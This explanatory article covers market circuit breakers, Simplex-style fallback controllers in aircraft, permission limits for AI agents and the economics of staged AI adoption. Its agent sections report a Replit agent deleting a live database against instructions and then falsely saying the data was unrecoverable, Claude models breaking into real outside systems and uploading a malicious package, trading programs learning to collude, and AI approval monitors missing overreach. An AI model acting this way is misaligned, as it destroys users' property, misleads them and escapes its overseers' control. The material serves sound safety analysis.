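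The ordinary bands apply only during the day. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, adds separate bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. These are based on the official closing price and the price of the last ordinary-sized trade before 7:45 p.m. For most shares, the lower band is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one.

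If a share closes at $50 and then trades at $48 in the evening, its overnight range is $38.40 to $60, compared with a daytime range of $47.50 to $52.50 for a $50 share. The overnight limits don't move with the market, and reaching one doesn't automatically pause trading. The exchange that lists the share can halt trading in it, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

Wide bands in a thin market give prices room to respond to news from Asia, but they also let a faulty program move a share's price much further at night than during the day before anything stops it. The exchanges copied the 20% figure from private venues that already traded overnight, and they plan to propose permanent rules once they have collected data. A rough limit is a reasonable start for a market this small, but brokers' own checks will matter more at night.

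### What happened when markets stopped

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy caused heavy selling when American markets opened. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Trading firms normally keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not yet opened for trading or had been paused, so the firms could not value the funds confidently or offset the risk of buying them.

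The bands could also delay a recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share but panicked selling has brought its price down to $40. With 5% bands, the price can at first rise only to $42. Buyers who know what the fund is worth push the price to the upper band, and trading may pause again. The exchanges have since changed how shares reopen after a pause to make repeated halts less likely.

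China's market-wide halt rule was in force for four trading days in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after the index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the index reached the 7% threshold about six minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January it did so a minute or two after trading resumed, and the day's trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

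The Chinese thresholds were unusually close together. With the index's previous close at 6,000, only 120 points would separate the first halt from the market's closure, compared with 360 points between the first two American thresholds. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt therefore had good reason to do so quickly, before the market closed.

The American market-wide halts had their first real test under the present thresholds in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread:

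| Date | Start of the 7% halt | S&P 500's fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, so China's experience was not repeated. But on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own safeguard, and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures at the same time, so the calming can't be attributed entirely to the halts. Still, the market reopened in an orderly way all four times, which is much better evidence for the halts than China's two failures.

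South Korea has used circuit breakers far more often. The halt on 6 November 2026 was the Korea Exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The KOSPI had dropped more than 8% by 9:03 a.m., after heavy losses in American technology shares. A fixed threshold designed for emergencies seems to have triggered halts almost monthly.

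Korea also has a rule specifically for automated trading, called a "sidecar". It temporarily restricts program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, when futures prices move sharply. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the exchange activated sidecars on both of its main markets early on 28 July, after the KOSPI index opened more than 5% down. The index still went on to fall 8%, and the exchange halted all trading for 20 minutes. Restricting program trading may have slowed the fall, but it was not enough to stop it when investors wanted to sell because of oil prices and interest rates.

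Evidence on pauses in single shares is more precise because there have been thousands of them. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, compared paused shares on Nasdaq with similar episodes that had no pause. The pauses interrupted short-term price trends and helped traders find a price that reflected the available information, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. An exchange therefore can't judge a pause only by whether it calms trading.

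### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt may also change how traders behave. If they expect trading to stop at a 7% fall, those who need to sell may rush to do so at 6%, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) used a theoretical model to show how traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward and make prices more volatile. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) add another reason to trade early. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their risk while the market is closed, so they have to sell before a halt. They must sell to more pessimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price.

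Measuring the effect is difficult because a market close to a halt is already falling. Suppose the index is down 6.5%, and its random movements over the rest of the day have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Even if no trader cares about the halt, the chance of reaching 7% at some point is

2 × [1 − Φ(0.5 / 1.5)] ≈ 74%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the market is twice as volatile as usual, the chance is about 87%. A researcher who assumed normal volatility would mistake this 13-point difference for a magnet effect.

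Researchers therefore look for prices that speed up near a limit by more than recent trends and volatility would predict, or compare markets or periods with different rules. The results vary. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that Taiwanese shares clearly accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain.

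The difference in rules probably explains part of this. A Taiwanese share could not trade beyond its limit until the next day, which can be ruinous for a trader who needs to sell, whereas in Spain a short auction delayed trading by only a few minutes. The same reasoning fits the American and Chinese market-wide halts, though two days in China are too few to distinguish a rush to beat the closure from selling that would have happened anyway. An exchange that wants to avoid a magnet effect should keep its first halt short, guarantee a reopening and set the next threshold well beyond the first.

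### Missing buyers and other markets

A halt gives buyers time to arrive but doesn't make them want to buy. It worked well in the E-mini market in 2010 because many traders thought the price had fallen too far. On 16 March 2020, trading halted for 15 minutes, and many investors decided during the halt that shares were worth even less.

Halting one market also doesn't stop trading elsewhere. CME Group pointed out that share prices continued to fall steeply after the E-mini pause, even though the two markets had moved almost in step until then. The American market-wide halts now cover both shares and options, and futures exchanges coordinate with them. But *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide from the law firm Sidley published in the month of the four halts, shows that futures also had their own limits, including a 5% limit on overnight trading in certain share-index contracts. Investors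 who can't sell shares can instead sell foreign funds, bonds or currencies.

Trading halts do the most harm to people who need money immediately. A fund that must repay investors during a halt may sell assets that are still trading, and so disrupt a market that was calm. People trying to buy at a low price also lose the opportunity. The harm is modest for a 15-minute pause but grows quickly if the market stays closed.

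### Trading systems that use AI

Most of these safeguards work regardless of what kind of software caused the problem. Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders from a broker's AI system just as it does to orders from a 20-year-old router, and a price band works even if nobody understands the model. This is an advantage over rules that require an explanation of each decision.

Central banks worry more about many systems acting alike. In its April 2025 report on AI, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early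 stage of monitoring AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

Similar models could weaken the protection that many independent traders provide. Suppose ten firms offer to buy a share, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing after a shock. The chance that all ten withdraw is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they all use the same model. For real firms, the chance would be somewhere in between, as in the Flash Crash, when separately designed systems withdrew together because they were reacting to the same falling prices.

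Existing halts would limit the damage from such a withdrawal, but they might not end it. If the same models process the same data after 15 minutes, they may produce the same decisions. The International Monetary Fund recommended in October 2024 that regulators consider new or modified circuit breakers for AI-driven markets and review the rules on how much collateral traders must post. A longer halt would give people more time to intervene, but it would also give traders more reason to sell before it began. Requiring some firms to keep offering prices during a shock would address the shortage of buyers more directly, although those firms would want payment for taking that risk.

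Halts don't prevent harm that occurs without sudden price moves. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations in which trading programs that learned by trial and error came to earn collusive profits without communicating or being told to cooperate. This may be harder to sustain in real markets, which have many more competitors. If it did happen, other investors would trade at slightly worse prices every day, and no price band would trigger a pause. A regulator would have to examine months of the firms' orders and profits to find it.

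## Restricting what a capable system may do

Unlike a stock exchange, which can suspend trading while people look for a fault, an aircraft has to keep flying, so something else must take over in time if its main controller fails. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A capable but not fully verified controller runs the system while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it cannot recover from.

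Crenshaw (2008) describes combining a simple control algorithm with a more capable one, so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second. The capable controller may take any action, as long as the simple one could still bring the system back to safety afterwards.

### How the switch decides

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a much faster one. Checking whether a finished list is in order takes only one pass through it. The computer can therefore run the fast program first and use the slow one if the result is late or out of order. It also has to stop the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, because a list with missing entries can still be in order.

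A command to an aircraft or a car is harder to check because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one, so the switch relies on an easier test. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable ones, in which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall 30 metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but if it needs 40 metres to stop, that state isn't recoverable.

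If x is the present state, u the proposed command and F(x, u) the state it would lead to, the rule is:

allow u if F(x, u) is recoverable; otherwise use the simple controller's command

For the car, the simple controller just brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. Suppose the switch checks a new command every half-second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s:

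| Distance from the wall | Proposed command | Distance half a second later | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | Hold speed | 55 m | 40 m | Allow |
| 55 m | Hold speed | 45 m | 40 m | Allow |
| 55 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 44.5 m | 48.4 m | Brake |
| 45 m | Hold speed | 35 m | 40 m | Brake |

In the last row, the car brakes from 45 metres away and stops 5 metres short of the wall. Every allowed command leaves the car in a recoverable state, and so does braking from a recoverable state. So a car that starts in a recoverable state never hits the wall, however bad the capable controller's commands are.

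### What engineers must verify

The proof holds whatever the capable controller does, so that controller can be a neural network or even a person. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The manufacturer can't verify the patient's behavior, so it has to make the pump safe whatever the patient does.

Engineers still have to verify everything else. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite any fault the designers have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the switching logic both run correctly in every control cycle. If a computer crash disables both, the car has no protection.

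For unmanned aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) specifies the parts of this design. The recovery function, the monitor, the switch and an input manager that checks incoming data all need enough evidence to satisfy the aircraft's safety assessment. The complex function can be a machine-learning model or an off-the-shelf product whose source code nobody can inspect. Its developer can also improve it after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which is a considerable advantage for software that changes every few weeks.

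The proof holds only if the model of the vehicle is accurate. On a wet road, the car in the example might brake at only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres to stop. It would still start braking 45 metres from the wall, and would hit it at about 23 km/h. The designer could assume wet roads, but the system would then brake earlier on dry ones too.

A monitor and a fallback cost money and add new ways to fail. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) advise against adding them when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller even with a monitor and a fallback in place.

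### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Airliners have used a version of this idea for decades. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha described the design. Sha says the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the simpler one can fly it stably.

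The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors human pilots, has the best-documented record of these systems. It entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It relies on prediction because the states from which a fighter can recover over mountains can't be written in one line, unlike those for a car and a wall.

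Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system, which the company helped develop, has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory projects that the system will prevent 98% of such crashes.

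Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* covers three incidents involving the F-22, which uses a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with all three saves, whereas Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. But there is little doubt about a case like the unconscious student's, and a dozen such cases would be strong evidence that a simple fallback can prevent deaths. They would be weaker evidence about fallbacks for learned controllers, which may fail more often than trained pilots and in stranger ways.

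Preventing collisions was only the third requirement for Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The reason for this order is that pilots can switch the system off. During its development, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

A hypothetical example shows why this order makes sense. Suppose a fleet would have ten such crashes over some period. A sensitive system could prevent nine of them, but it also takes over needlessly 50 times, so pilots switch it off half the time and it prevents only four or five. A less sensitive system could prevent only eight, but it takes over needlessly just five times, so pilots leave it on and it prevents all eight.

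In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a takeover by Auto GCAS after that point doesn't count as a nuisance.

### MCAS, a simple function with too much authority

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a simple automatic function can be dangerous. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is much simpler than an autopilot, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. Two MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

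MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down in normal flight. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing had also given MCAS more authority during development. The Seattle Times reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that the safety analysis sent to the regulator allowed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. MCAS could also act again each time the pilots responded. Since the stabiliser could move less than 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, two uncorrected activations were enough to push it to its limit. The limit on each activation gave little protection because Boeing had not restricted the total movement MCAS could command.

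Auto GCAS can also overrule a pilot, but its designers assumed that its inputs would sometimes be wrong. It doesn't act if a system it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre. ASTM similarly expects the input manager to compare independent measurements with each other and with how aircraft are known to behave. Even a basic comparison of the two angle sensors would have revealed the fault on the Indonesian flight.

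Boeing's repair mainly limited what MCAS could do. The revised system compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. American regulators let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

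### What a fallback costs

A cautious monitor takes over when it doesn't need to. If the designer of the braking system assumes wet roads, the car brakes once it is less than 60 metres from the wall, instead of 50. On a dry day, it would brake unnecessarily for a driver who meant to turn off 55 metres before the wall. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* concludes that the switching logic depends on how well designers can describe the states from which the backup can recover. If the description is rough, they have to leave a wide margin.

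Handing control back as soon as the car is safe is also a problem, because the capable controller may immediately head for the wall again. The two controllers will then alternate several times a second, which wears out machinery and frightens passengers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* recommends a minimum waiting time before the switch back, so that the simple controller can stabilise the vehicle. A gentler safety filter changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires, such as by braking lightly, but it needs more computation.

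A faulty sensor can cause a crash even when the switch works as designed. If the distance sensor in the example reads 10 metres too high, the monitor lets the car hold its speed when it is actually 45 metres from the wall. The car brakes half a second later, at 35 metres, and hits the wall at about 25 km/h.

The most basic limitation is that some tasks have no known safe state. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit, but an aircraft may sometimes have to choose between hitting the ground and entering forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, even though it may then cross another boundary. Outside engineering, the choice of fallback can itself be controversial. In uncertain cases, a bail system that defaults to release puts the risk on the public, while one that defaults to detention puts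 it on the defendants.

### Learned components in aircraft

Regulators haven't yet settled how to approve machine learning in aircraft. In a paper for a September conference, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), listed detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance proposed in June 2026. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, had planned to publish a machine-learning standard with the American body SAE by the end of 2026. In November, *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, still described the standard as in development.

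EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. An AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Simplex follows the same reasoning, since engineers have to prove less about a component when they have a reliable check on it.

A learned system's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. *GURU* points out that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when people need them most. A second copy of the same network doesn't help much either, because it will make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors. It applies the idea to perception, where the danger is that a network fails to detect an obstacle.

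Sometimes engineers can check every answer in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) is about software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice is already in a table, but the full table is far too large for current flight computers. Even a version about 180 times smaller needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

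Christensen and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce simplified versions of the table. They compared the network's answer with the table's at every point and stored the points where the network was wrong in a small second table. The software checks the second table first and uses the network only if the point isn't there. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of the points right. Together, the network and second table shrank one of the two systems almost a thousandfold.

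The result matches the original table at every listed point, so using a neural network this way loses no accuracy at those points. But real encounters fall between them, and the tables for complete systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. The method also requires the right answers in advance, which a bank or a court doesn't have.

### The ladder of agent permissions

An AI agent that answers customers or writes software rarely has a verified simple controller as a backup. Nobody can list the recoverable states of a company's email, files and bank accounts. Institutions therefore rely mostly on fixed limits to what the agent may do and on people who approve its actions.

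These permissions form a ladder. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle 200 supplier invoices a day:

| Permission | What the agent may do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up invoices and contracts and answer questions | It misinforms staff or reveals confidential terms |
| Propose | Draft payments for a clerk to enter | It leaves out a better option, such as disputing the invoice |
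| Act with approval | Pay once the clerk approves | The clerk approves a false invoice without reading it |
| Act alone within limits | Pay known suppliers up to $500 each and $20,000 a day in total | It wastes up to $20,000 a day until someone notices |

EASA's levels of automation for aviation follow a similar progression, from supplying information to assisting people, acting under their oversight, and finally operating with little or no human intervention.

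The company doesn't have to use the same level of automation for every invoice. If 150 of them are small and come from known suppliers, the agent can pay those without the clerk's review, and the clerk can concentrate on the other 50. At three minutes per invoice, the clerk's review takes two and a half hours instead of ten. A limit on the daily total is essential because, with only a limit of $500 per payment, a faulty agent could make a thousand payments and spend $500,000. Similarly, each MCAS movement was limited, but the system could repeat it.

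An agent that can only propose may still have real authority, because it picks the options. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) distinguishes an agent's freedom to reason, to select options and to act, and would limit only the last two. Limiting its actions alone isn't enough. If an agent picks three investments to show an adviser, all three can satisfy every rule even though the best available investment is left out.

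De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander, designed a system in which the options come from outside the agent and doing nothing is always a possible outcome. When they tested it on several financial scenarios, it stopped the agent from dictating the result, although some options still came up disproportionately often. They measured the agent's influence but not whether the decisions were better, so a bank would still need to find out whether its customers benefit.

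### Choosing permissions for a task

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, offer a method for setting permissions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They argue that researchers don't yet understand AI systems' abilities and tendencies well enough to rely on them. An institution can act sooner on three things outside the system:

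- the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it works
- its affordances, meaning the resources it could use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account
- its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do with them

A company might use an agent to fix errors in its payroll software. The company first considers whether the work is high-stakes and whether a mistake could spread to connected systems, such as the bank that pays the salaries. It then asks whether the agent needs each tool or kind of access. The agent has to read the code and run tests, but it can test on invented salary records, so it doesn't need a connection to the real ones. Finally, the company grants only the permissions the agent needs to finish, which computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege. An agent that needs to read the error log, for example,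 doesn't also get permission to delete it.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, enforces several of these choices at once. It is a separate computer, or a walled-off part of one, where the agent can run programs without reaching anything else. The agent can work freely there because most of its mistakes don't affect anything outside it.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI systems into riskier work with wider permissions. They also warn that a future system might persuade badly informed users to grant it more permissions. The person who can widen an agent's permissions should therefore not be the one rushing to finish a task with it. The playbook doesn't test the method or estimate how much risk it removes, but a company can apply the method without solving any open research problem.

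Least privilege is also the first of ten principles for managing agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with contributors from 13 countries. The others include run-time assurance, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. Some of the principles have established tools, but researchers are still working on methods for groups of interacting agents.

### Limits that weren't there

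In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin had given the agent an instruction, but the software did not enforce it, and the agent still had the same access to the live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced two measures that would not depend on the agent's decisions. The company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and it would add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

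A more serious failure occurred in tests by the AI company Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

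Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Isolation was supposed to make the tests safe, so the testers could give the models tasks that would be harmful anywhere else. Without it, the only remaining protection was the models' own judgement, which also failed.

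The two cases call for different remedies. Replit needed a technical limit instead of an instruction. Anthropic had intended to have such a limit and needed to check that it worked, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before starting. The trading firm Knight Capital made a related mistake in 2012, when its position limit could not block orders. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and these two seem to be good examples.

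### How much useful work the limits cost

Tight permissions can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), using a system designed to protect agents from instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page. One model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model reads the outside material but can't take any actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

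On a standard collection of office, banking and travel tasks, the restricted agent completed 77% with provable security, while an unrestricted agent completed 84%. The restriction therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

This trade-off seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would be a poor one for an agent that only summarises public web pages. The drawbacks also depend on the task. If the user asks an agent to follow whatever instructions are in an email, the plan has to come from the email, which the system is designed to distrust.

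Isolation prevents an agent from doing some work, but it can also save people work, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable needs less supervision. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced its coding agent's requests for approval by 84% in internal use. Suppose a programmer used to get 100 requests a day and spent 20 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in all. With 16 requests, she could spend two minutes on each without taking longer.

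### Approving without reading

The main weakness of requiring human approval is that people stop paying attention. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and automation bias is likely to be worse when the hundredth request looks like the previous 99. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests.

That figure doesn't show how many people approve without reading, since most of the requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and its users reject 70, for an approval rate of 93%. Users who read carefully could stop all 20 harmful requests, while users who reject at random would probably stop only one or two.

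A company could check whether reviewers read the requests they approve by planting harmless test requests that a careful reader should reject and counting how many get through. It could also record how long people take to decide, since someone who approves a long command within a second of seeing it has hardly reviewed it.

Many experienced users stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let its coding agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each command. This can be a sensible use of attention, but it doesn't protect against an action that causes damage before anyone can interrupt.

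Developers have started using another AI model to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's version blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but in a test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It resembles the monitor in a Simplex system, except that nobody has verified it. An agent supervised this way still needs a spending cap and a sandbox for the actions that the monitor lets through.

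## Reversibility and granting authority in stages

A spending cap or a sandbox limits the damage an AI agent can do now. Whoever sets these limits also has to decide when to relax them and what to find out before doing so. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on land that nobody could later restore.

### The value of waiting

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris whose route would destroy public forest. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and choose the option with the higher total. Henry proved that this leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. They can still build the road later if they leave the forest alone, but they can't undo cutting it down. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation,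 Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made much the same argument about developing natural land.

Suppose an insurer can hand all its claims decisions to an AI system, with a 60% chance of gaining $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $120 million. The expected gain is 0.6 × $100 million − 0.4 × $120 million = $12 million, so on expected value alone the insurer should go ahead.

The insurer could instead use a limited system for a year to find out whether full automation would work. If it would, the delay costs $20 million and the insurer still gains $80 million. If it wouldn't, the insurer never adopts it and loses nothing. The expected gain is 0.6 × $80 million = $48 million, four times as much.

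This calculation assumes that the insurer can't undo full automation. If it can, and a bad outcome then costs c million dollars in total, adopting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × c, which exceeds 48 if c is less than 30. That total has to include the harm done before the insurer notices the problem and the cost of switching back. Adopting now is also better if the insurer is confident enough of success, which with these payoffs means a probability above about 86%.

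Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model and gives a general formula:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₁ is the later benefit of committing, B₀ is the later benefit of not committing, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the outcome, and the second is the value of choosing before learning it. The difference can't be negative, because someone with extra information can still make the choice they would have made without it.

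In the example, choosing after the trial year is worth $48 million. Without new information, automating a year late would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 120 = 0, so all $48 million comes from what the insurer learns. The net gain from waiting is $36 million, because the insurer gives up the $12 million it could expect from automating immediately. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses "quasi-option value" to mean this net gain.

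The original results concern all-or-nothing choices. They don't always hold when a planner can commit by degrees, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that they hold more widely than economists had generally recognised. One exception is a planner who is very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

Option value can also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. Similarly, an insurer that has badly misjudged the 40% or the $120 million would gain more from correcting those figures than from refining its estimate of option value.

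### When waiting doesn't pay

Waiting is worthwhile only if the insurer learns something. Suppose the trial year would expose a bad system with probability q, and the insurer adopts full automation if it sees no problem. Waiting is then worth $48q million, which exceeds $12 million only if q is above 25%. If nobody checks the refused claims during the trial, q could easily be lower than that.

Some harms appear only after a system is in wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn about harms. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first year equals the share of the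 economy that has adopted the technology, so people learn about harms only by adopting it.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 a year if everyone uses it, and there is a 40% chance that it also causes harm of 200 a year. Over two years, ignoring interest, Gans's model gives these expected gains:

| First-year adoption | If society can undo it | If society can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
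| Three-quarters | 65 | 42.5 |
| Full | 80 | 40 |

If society can undo full adoption, adopting fully at once is best, even when the chance of harm is 60%. The first year then has an expected loss of 20, but there is a 40% chance of finding that the technology is safe and gaining 100 in the second year. If society can't undo full adoption, partial adoption is best by a small margin when the chance of harm is 40%. The ability to undo full adoption is worth 40, far more than the gain from choosing the right pace.

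The right model depends on the harm. An insurer can find many faults by running new software on old claims, without affecting customers. But this test can't show whether claimants will learn to game the system or staff will stop checking it. A pilot helps with such problems, but a small one will probably miss rare harms. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 customers has less than a 10% chance of including anyone it affects.

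Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. At those rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers if it waited a year to adopt AI support. The trial didn't measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness, so nobody yet knows how many deaths the delay would cause. Waiting leaves the software decision open, but a hospital still has to weigh the harm that waiting may do to patients.

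### How an early system gets locked in

A limited system can become permanent by accident. Staff build their routines around it, other software comes to depend on it, and replacing it means paying for installation again. Tewari (2026), who works at an investment firm, models this problem in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* for companies that expect AI to keep improving. Tewari compares deploying now, waiting, and running a pilot that teaches the company how to use AI without committing it to a particular system.

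Suppose today's AI would earn a company $100,000 a year and cost $150,000 to install. Next year's AI will earn either $100,000 or $300,000 a year, with equal probability. A system installed now would capture only a fifth of any improvement. A pilot costs $10,000 and would make the company 20% better at using whatever it installs next year.

| Forecast for next year's AI | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot |
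|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or $300,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| $150,000 or $350,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |

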